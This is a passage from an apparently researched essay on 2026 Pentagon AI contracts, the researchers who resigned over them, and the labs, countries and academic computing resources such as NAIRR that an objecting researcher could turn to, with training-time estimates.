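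OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline and claimed it protected the same two limits. Its staff protested, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI said in a statement on 8 July that its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the company had published only a small part of the contract when Nolan wrote in May, and the unpublished clauses could weaken these promises.

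Google took longer. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on the company because it had walked away from a military contract in 2018. Their doubts grew when several Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But on 27 April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse.

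IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) describes the contract as barring autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. But lawyers told Nolan that the contract's wording, that Google's technology "should not be used for" these purposes, imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's published terms contain no such clause and seem to give a firmer guarantee on surveillance, so on the available evidence Google gave up more.

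By autumn most of the industry had signed. The signers were Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, citing a BBC report.

### Who left

The first resignations were at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, left in early March, about a week after the deal. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy. Max Schwarzer, a vice president for research, left for Anthropic the same week. In his announcement, he talked about returning to hands-on research and did not mention the contract, though the timing could suggest a connection.

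Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the company's Pentagon deal before he gave up. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), he describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sending it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. Google did not announce the signing internally, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night. He found he could no longer work and left on 9 June. By then he knew of one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass".

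Two more DeepMind departures became public in October. Andreas Kirsch had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist there, but he stayed for about five more months. When he left, he told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for deploying AI in classified settings or for developing superintelligence safely. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned about two weeks later because of Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she objected to current contracts rather than a speculative AI apocalypse. The Indian business newspaper Mint quotes her view that the technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

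| Name | Role | Left | Stated reason | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of hardware and robotics, OpenAI | March 2026 | Too little deliberation over surveillance and lethal autonomy | None announced when she left |
| Max Schwarzer | Vice president for research, OpenAI | March 2026 | Return to hands-on research; did not cite the contract | Anthropic |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | 9 June 2026 | Google signed without binding limits | Joined no company; independent researcher |
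| René Mayrhofer | Director, Android platform security, Google | Notice from mid-June to August 2026 | Management had "lost its moral compass" | None announced; has long held a professorship in Linz, Austria |
| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Early October 2026 | Inadequate oversight of classified and military use | None announced |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Growing work with the US and Israeli militaries | None announced |

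Jeff Dean doesn't belong in the table because no public evidence ties his departure from Google to its Pentagon contract. Dean, who was Google's chief scientist and a leader of Gemini, had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He signed the brief for Anthropic, stayed when Google made its own deal, and left for a start-up in the summer. Turner, who had publicly criticised him for staying, welcomed the departure as consistent with the pledge but acknowledged that the motive was unknown.

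The only person in the table known to have joined a rival lab is the one who did not mention the contract. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and chose to be unemployed for a while. In Dennis (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*, Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, says that he admires the leavers' position but that their Google salaries let them "afford to have whatever position they want". He is probably right about the money for at least some of them, but that doesn't explain why many colleagues on similar salaries stayed.

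### Signing and resigning

The April letter started with about 600 names, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that it had about a thousand by early May. Four people are publicly known to have left Google over the contract. Even if the real number is several times higher, roughly one signer in a hundred resigned.

The number of resignations may well be higher. The BBC spoke to several people who had recently quit DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), and not all of them gave their names. Liguori said that staff feared retaliation and felt watched, in an interview reported in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. She also said that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for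 life, a kind of term that OpenAI's exit agreements made notorious in 2024. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

Few of the signers resigned, but that does not mean most would join a classified project. Those who did nothing kept their jobs, work and colleagues at Google, whereas joining a classified project would require them to apply for a clearance and accept its rules. The reluctance to disrupt their lives that kept most signers at Google could therefore keep many of them out of the project. But declining to apply would be harder if it meant losing their jobs, which nobody at Google faced in April.

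The signers' demand was also broader than the leavers' complaints. The signers asked Google to reject all classified work, because they believed only that would guarantee that the company had no part in serious harm. Turner signed the letter but thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit, and his own proposal would have allowed missile defence, for example. Kalinowski and Anthropic accepted military work within limits. Some of those who left in 2026 might therefore have been willing to join a government project with enforceable restrictions on how it used the results, much as Bacher joined Los Alamos once the lab had agreed to stay civilian.

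### Why Google gave way in 2018

Google had reacted differently in 2018, when its staff protested against Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage to help the Pentagon find targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Google's involvement, and about a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those prohibitions in February 2025.

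So only a tiny proportion of signers resigned in 2018 too, but Google still gave way. The 2018 petition was much bigger relative to the company. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees that spring, so nearly one in twenty signed. It now has roughly 190,000, so a thousand signers are about one in two hundred. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2026 organisers, since many of their colleagues had never heard of the deal.

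Google had made it harder for them to hear of it. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company learned from that episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thinks that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers, who were never well organised because employers used to treat them so well. Companies want to move money into AI and hope it may replace some of their engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher also told Fortune that automation was making internal pushback harder.

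The argument about layoffs is convincing for the average software engineer but less so for the people who build frontier models, whom other labs still want to hire. Turner planned his campaign on the assumption that a few stars mattered more than a hundred engineers. About 250 colleagues signed his separate petition urging Dean to use his influence. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and he infers from the weak contract that Dean never made that threat. Turner says this is a guess, and Google might have signed anyway.

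Competition probably explains more. In 2018 Google could drop Maven without much fear of the consequences. In 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so if Google had refused, it would have lost the business without denying the Pentagon anything. Google had also just seen Anthropic punished for refusing. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did, though he thinks a second large refusal might have encouraged others to refuse. Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies the system, and Maven's users were among the first the Pentagon moved from Claude to other models.

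A staff protest had already failed once at DeepMind. In May 2024, nearly 200 employees, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google had taken no decisive action, so by 2026 the company's managers had good evidence that they could ignore such a letter.

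Protest still has some effect. It contributed to the Pentagon's hesitation over Google in March, and bad publicity helped push OpenAI to renegotiate. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review, which Turner counts in its favour. But the contract the 2026 letter was about went ahead.

### What older surveys asked

For a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Catherine Aiken and two colleagues surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry. About a quarter felt negative about working on AI research funded by the Department of Defense, and the rest divided fairly evenly between positive and neutral. The most common worry among those who objected was how the Pentagon would use the results.

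In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences whether researchers should work on particular military applications. Most of the 524 who replied opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer opposed work on military logistics. Fewer than one in five of those invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

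Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine, and neither covered working in secret under a clearance. They still help explain why "all lawful" terms caused so much trouble. A researcher who was content to improve the Army's supply chains but appalled by autonomous weapons could once choose between projects. Under the 2026 contracts, the same model may be used for both, and its makers won't know how it is being used. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that things they had worked to improve might now help to harm people.

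### Where an objector could go

Anthropic is the obvious destination, and it can certainly afford to hire researchers. Its stock market listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Reported valuations range from about $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion. The company claims that the designation has cost it billions in lost business, but it can evidently still raise money from investors. It also trains some of the best models in the world, so researchers who move there keep doing frontier work.

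Anthropic is a less suitable destination for someone who objects to all military work. It put Claude on classified systems before the dispute, and Claude would presumably still be there if the Pentagon had accepted the company's two exclusions. A settlement or a win in court could bring it back. Even Michael, while calling the company a supply-chain risk, described its cyber-focused Mythos model as a "separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. Someone like Kalinowski, who wanted better limits, might be comfortable at Anthropic, but a researcher who wanted no part in war would have to consider what military work the company might later accept.

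Meta is also missing from the published list of signers, but in 2024 it made its Llama models available to American defence agencies and their contractors. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, are not on the list either. Their absence is only weak evidence that they do no classified work, since a firm can do such work without announcing it. Each raised about $2 billion in a single round in 2025, enough for excellent salaries and a good deal of research but not for the largest computing clusters.

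A start-up that researchers join to avoid classified work can soon take it on. Former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, which raised about $2 billion in 2025 and within a year had signed a classified agreement alongside Google. A young company that needs revenue and political goodwill may find it harder than Google does to refuse the Pentagon. Anyone joining one as a matter of conscience would be wise to get its policy in writing, but that may not be enough, since Google's staff had a written policy too.

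Computing power is the main weakness of leaving for another company. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have signed classified agreements, and Safe Superintelligence has relied on Google's chips. The three suppliers can currently serve both Anthropic and the Pentagon, but they might have had to choose if Hegseth's first version of the ban had held and had extended to selling services to Anthropic.

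The situation at the end of 2026 is a version of form A, in which some firms do classified work and others stay commercial. Objectors can still find well-paid frontier jobs in the United States, though mainly at one company, and they keep access to ordinary tools. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents.

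Under form B, a merger of the leading labs, this option would mostly disappear. Anthropic would be an obvious lab to include despite its quarrel with the Pentagon over contract terms, because the government would still want its researchers and models. Objectors would be left with the smaller start-ups, which might survive as employers but would fall behind in computing power. Under form C, which also blocks private frontier training, commercial firms could still offer work on products and smaller models. The government might not need to act against those firms directly, because the cloud companies that supply them are already government contractors.

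## Yann LeCun's Paris company and other AI labs outside the United States

If the leading American labs merged into one classified project, a researcher who refused to join might look for work abroad. Yann LeCun's departure from Meta is a good test of how easily a famous researcher can start again there. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for early work on neural networks. Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. Less than a month later, Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was in talks with investors that would value his unlaunched company at about $3.5 billion.

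Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs is based in Paris. On 10 March 2026, when it was less than three months old, it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The founders had planned to raise €500 million and raised nearly twice that. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* points out that the company had no product and no research result in its own name at the time.

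AMI is trying to build "world models", AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in a text, and LeCun thinks they can't truly reason or plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses images or video into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, then learns to predict how that description will change. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to predict where a bouncing ball will go but not what its surface looks like. In December 2025 LeCun and some of AMI's future engineers published a small model of this kind. It reportedly matched slightly larger models at understanding images, which LeMagIT considered unremarkable, but LeMagIT noted that it needed only about a third of the decoding work.

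Several of LeCun's colleagues came with him. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, once worked in Meta's research lab, and Laurent Solly, the chief operating officer, ran Meta's European business. Saining Xie, who had worked at Google DeepMind, became chief science officer. AMI had about a dozen researchers in March and planned to have 50 within six months. Sacra, which analyses private companies, lists computing and talent as AMI's two main costs, but AMI has published no figure for its computing power. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that LeBrun warned investors not to expect a product in three months or revenue in six. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that the leading world-model companies, including AMI, were still vague about what they would sell.

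A leading researcher can raise a billion dollars outside the United States and bring colleagues along, as LeCun did. But he left Meta over the direction of AI research, not secrecy. He had been publishing his ideas since at least 2022, so Meta could hardly claim them as secrets. He needed no visa because he holds both French and American citizenship. He also chose a line of work that most of the industry thought was unlikely to succeed. The US government had little reason to object to his move, but it might object if someone left a classified project to rebuild its main model in Paris.

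AMI has ties to the United States. It opened with an office in New York, and its investors include Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment office. AMI also lists as a backer Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault, the holding company of the family behind the Rafale fighter jet. A minority shareholder doesn't decide what a lab builds, but a researcher who objects to all military work might want to ask about Dassault's investment.

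### Other labs, and how far behind they are

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 points. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download, were Chinese. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi, the phone maker, claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and cited 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3.

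| Destination | Money | Computing power | Standing on the index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Paris | €1.7 billion in September 2025; $830 million of debt in March 2026 | 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips planned near Paris | Not among the leading open models |
| Ineffable Intelligence, London | $1.1 billion | Undisclosed | Not building a comparable model |
| Google DeepMind, London | Google's revenue | Google's data centres and chips | Frontier lab; announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, after these scores |
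| Cohere, Toronto | About $600 million in 2025 | Up to C$240 million in federal support | Not among the leading models |
| AI21 Labs, Tel Aviv | About $336 million by the end of 2023 | Undisclosed | Not among the leading models |
| G42, Abu Dhabi, and Humain, Riyadh | State backing | US approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 GB300-class chips each | Not among the leading models |
| Z.ai, Beijing | More than $500 million from its January 2026 listing | Undisclosed | 45 (GLM-5.3) |
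| Moonshot AI, Beijing | About $500 million in a round reported around the end of 2025 | Undisclosed | 44 (Kimi K3) |

Mistral is the European-owned company closest to being a frontier lab. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, founded it in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. Its planned cluster near Paris is large for Europe, but xAI already had about 200,000 older chips at one site in Memphis in 2025. If Mistral's loan covers the full cost of its cluster, AMI's entire seed round would buy about 17,000 of the chips Mistral plans to use, with nothing left for salaries. Mistral signed an agreement with the French armed forces in January 2026, so it would suit someone who objects to American secrecy better than someone who objects to military work.

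David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is the company most similar to AMI. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and he wants to build a "superlearner" that acquires skills without human data. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, reports that the company has raised $1.1 billion. LeCun and Silver have therefore each raised more than a billion dollars in Europe within a few months, though both were already among the best-known people in the field. Neither company has shown that it can train a model as capable as those of the leading American labs.

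Google DeepMind still offers frontier work in London, but researchers who moved there would be working for Google, which has a Pentagon contract. British law also allows noncompetes, which California bans. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up objectors might consider, has an office in Tel Aviv, but it is also an American company.

Canada is probably the easiest move for someone who wants to keep publishing. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, had about 1,000 students and researchers in 2022. The Gulf states pay very well and offer more computing power than Canada or Israel probably will, but their labs depend on ruling families and state funds, so they are a poor fit for someone trying to avoid government control.

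The Chinese labs have the strongest models outside American ownership. A gap of about twelve index points doesn't convert neatly into time, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated the lag on cyber tasks. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It might be larger for other skills.

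Some researchers have already moved from American labs to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. An American who followed them would face legal limits on the help they could give, and the Chinese government has at least as much influence over Chinese companies as the US government has over American ones.

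### What Washington could still reach

Almost all these labs, including some of the Chinese ones, have trained on Nvidia chips. Taiwanese factories make the chips, but US export rules cover chips made anywhere with certain American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies, including Britain, Canada and France, but not Israel or the Gulf states. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and approved large sales to G42 and Humain that November, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements. If the US government wanted to hold back foreign rivals to its secret project, it could revive such caps or attach conditions about who may use the chips.

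There is a good precedent from the Manhattan Project. Early in 1943 the Americans stopped sharing most of their research with the British and refugee scientists at the Montreal laboratory, which Rasetti had declined to join. They had also contracted for Canada's uranium and heavy water, which the laboratory needed, and its work nearly stopped. It recovered only after Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement in August, which barred each country from passing information to third parties without the other's consent.

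That agreement also restricted individuals. Late in 1944 Hans von Halban, who had been the laboratory's first director, visited his old chief in liberated Paris. General Groves was furious, and Halban could not leave North America for about a year afterwards, although he was neither an American nor an employee of the American government. An AI project that included Britain or Canada could similarly restrict researchers there, because those governments would have their own secrecy laws and a strong interest in keeping Washington's trust.

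France would be a safer choice if it stayed outside the project, but its government could still face pressure over chips and has its own secrets to protect. French officials already vet people who want to work in some sensitive laboratories.

The US government can sometimes stop people from leaving the country. The Supreme Court held in *Haig v. Agee* (1981) that the government could revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. Agee had access to secrets and was publishing them, so the case is a weak basis for keeping a researcher who never joined the project in the country. Immigration regulations give the government more direct power over foreigners, allowing officials to block the departure of someone whose scientific knowledge an enemy might use against the country's defence.

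### Britain's brief loss of access

In late September 2026 several outlets reported that Washington had stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from sharing new models with Britain's AISI, which normally tests them before release under voluntary agreements. Politico had originally reported only that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked the companies to hold back their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

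Anthropic appears to have followed the request, according to Mint. Earlier that month, before the request became public, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to certain American organisations. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes the latest case as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

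The White House soon relented. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list them all, so his statement does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan added that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

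"Stopped" is therefore too strong a word for a request that lasted only weeks. The request also concerned testing finished models, not jobs. But one of America's closest allies lost access without any new law or public order, and regained it by asking. A British lab full of people who had refused the American project might have less success asking, particularly if it depended on American models for everyday programming.

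### Researchers without US citizenship

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to comply. It believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which the company considered minor.

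The order was an export control from the Commerce Department, according to Fortune (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, in The National Law Review, calls it the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Some of the researchers it covered may well have helped build that model. They kept their jobs, but the order showed that a government can separate colleagues by nationality in an afternoon, without classifying anything or requiring anyone to apply for a clearance.

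A classified project would make the separation permanent for many foreign researchers, since ordinary clearances go only to citizens. But the project need not cover a whole company. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules could apply to small groups. A project designed this way could keep many foreign researchers in less sensitive jobs, though they might still leave once the most interesting work was classified.

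Under federal immigration rules, researchers on the main skilled-worker visas who resign or are dismissed can generally stay in the United States for up to 60 days, or until their authorised stay expires if that is sooner. Officials normally count from the last day of pay. Holders of an H-1B, the most common of these visas, can start a new job as soon as the new employer files a petition, but holders of an O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, must wait for approval. Permanent residents can stay as long as they like, although they, like visa holders, are usually ineligible for a security clearance.

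These rules would affect a large part of the field. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced where authors at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had taken their first degrees. Of the top fifth of researchers worldwide, 47% had studied in China and 18% in the United States. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had studied in China and 37% in the United States. The figures are old, and a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship because many people naturalise later. Still, the first eleven recruits Zuckerberg named for Meta's superintelligence team in 2025 had all taken their first degrees outside the United States, seven of them in China.

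Most foreign researchers in the United States would probably prefer to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. But when Canada offered 10,000 work permits to holders of American H-1B visas in July 2023, applicants filled the quota in about two days. Other governments would have good reason to make similar offers if an American project shut foreign researchers out.

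The United States has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had worked on American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist ties. When he decided to go home, officials kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. China secured his release in 1955. He had lost his best years in America to the delay, but it did China little lasting harm, and he went on to lead the country's missile programme.

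### Going back to China

A Chinese researcher who returned to China might find it hard to leave again. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be arrested. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

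In 2026 China applied the restrictions to two Chinese founders of Manus, an AI agent company that had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it. Beijing barred them from leaving China while it reviewed the sale, according to the Financial Times, and later ordered the companies to undo the deal. Chinese law lets the authorities stop any citizen from leaving on national security grounds, much as the Soviet government kept Kapitsa from leaving after a visit home. Beijing has published no general travel ban for AI staff, so someone considering a job in China can't easily find out beforehand whether taking it would mean giving up foreign travel.

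## The National AI Research Resource and what a researcher can do at a university

A researcher who wants to stay in the United States, but not in a secret project or a commercial lab, can look for a university post. Rasetti and Wiener were able to work at universities with modest equipment, but AI researchers often need more computing power than a university can afford. The federal government mainly tries to provide it through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics free use of computers owned by supercomputing centres and companies.

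### How NAIRR works

Planning for NAIRR began in 2020, and a federal task force recommended a pilot in 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computing research, launched the pilot on 24 January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but the pilot kept running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

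The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. On 1 September 2026 the agency announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years and says the pilot had served about 900 teams of researchers and educators.

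That comes to $7 million a year, which can be spent on operations, management and coordination but not on chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF also plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs, but that money pays for coordination and training, and each hub's partners must find the technology themselves, according to CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act this year to establish NAIRR in law, but Congress has not passed it, so an administration that lost interest could let NAIRR lapse.

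The best estimate of NAIRR's early capacity comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. In 2024 it calculated that the pilot's machines could together perform 3.77 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard hardware for training AI. But 87.5% of that capacity came from Summit, an old Oak Ridge supercomputer due to retire that October, and NAIRR projects got only part of each machine's time. NAIRR had allocated 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, enough for a single project to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

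In January 2026, the federally supported systems listed in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) included 1,360 H100-class chips at five sites and about 900 older A100s. The largest block of H100-class chips, 608, was in Texas. Other scientists use these machines too. Nvidia, Amazon and Google had offered cloud computing but were "on pause". NSF said that Voltage Park, a smaller cloud firm, had promised a million H100 hours. That would keep 1,000 chips busy for six weeks.

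Individual awards are small by industry standards. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas system for work on proteins. Dahan's sample request for a university course is for 3,000 GPU hours for 150 students. An older version of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests, but the committee that matches projects to machines can reduce them. Applying is quick, with proposals of less than three pages and a response within three months.

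### What academics have on campus

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and only 10% had access to any H100s. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Respondents came through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and about 60% were PhD students, so the survey probably describes an ordinary graduate student better than a professor with a large grant.

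An earlier CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers found, however, that more of them named talent than computing as a limit on their work, and that academics differed little from people in industry. But researchers who already used a lot of computing wanted more. A researcher leaving a frontier lab would belong to this group, though the survey predates the boom that followed ChatGPT.

Newer studies have looked at publications instead of opinions. Hao, Huang and colleagues found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) that access to GPUs was associated with more publishing success and more citations. This may partly be because strong groups attract both good students and money for chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws a more encouraging conclusion from papers at leading language-processing conferences.

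Some universities are much better equipped than the 2024 survey suggests. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a five-year, $50 million partnership under which the University of Utah is sharing a new cluster of 264 H200 chips with the rest of its state. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that a national initiative in Switzerland would give Swiss universities about 10,000 H100s.

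### How long a frontier model would take

A simple formula turns these chip counts into training times:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 can in theory perform nearly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the precision normally used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a reasonable estimate of useful work. At that rate, a thousand H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

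OpenAI never published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but CSET's calculations, which use estimates from the research group Epoch AI, imply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand chips with a combined speed of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would take about 1.6 years to do that much computation. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but these are inferred from the company's public remarks and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That run would take the same thousand chips about 40 years.

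| Computing power | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s, the typical academic's share in 2024 | 1,300 years | 32,000 years |
| Utah's 264 H200s | 6 years | 150 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.6 years | 40 years |
| Switzerland's 10,000 H100s | 2 months | 4 years |
| 200,000 chips, xAI's Memphis site in 2025 | 3 days | 10 weeks |

The table treats H200s and xAI's mixture of chips as H100s and assumes 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for an A100. It also assumes that one project has every chip around the clock, with no failures, and that the chips sit in one place with fast connections. NAIRR meets none of these conditions. Its rules give projects 12 months to use their computing, so even the GPT-4 run on 1,000 chips would not finish in time. Khandelwal and colleagues tested such formulas and found that estimates assuming chips always ran at full speed were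 too optimistic by a factor of six with default software settings, though careful tuning recovered most of the loss.

Training methods have improved since 2023, so matching GPT-4 no longer takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, which was released in December 2024 and beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. A thousand chips could do that training in about four months, although DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments. A well-supported university group might therefore match the frontier models of a few years ago, but it would have much more trouble matching current ones. Allen and Taufer note in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that the training compute of notable models has been doubling about every five months. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI found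 none that came from academia.

### Research that needs less computing

Even if each of Baker's 5,000 hours were on an H100, they would supply only about 1/2,800 of GPT-4's training compute, but that is enough for useful experiments. By Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements, it would more than cover training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which takes eight H100s about 15 days. A model with one billion parameters takes eight days on four H100s, which cost $130,000 to buy, or about 108 days on two gaming cards costing $4,000.

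Small models are good for finding out why a method works. When OpenAI's image model CLIP did unusually well in 2021, researchers attributed much of its success to the mathematical objective it was trained on. More careful comparisons later showed that they had overestimated the objective's role, but nobody ran those comparisons for three years. Commercial labs in a hurry have little reason to run them, and academics often cannot afford to.

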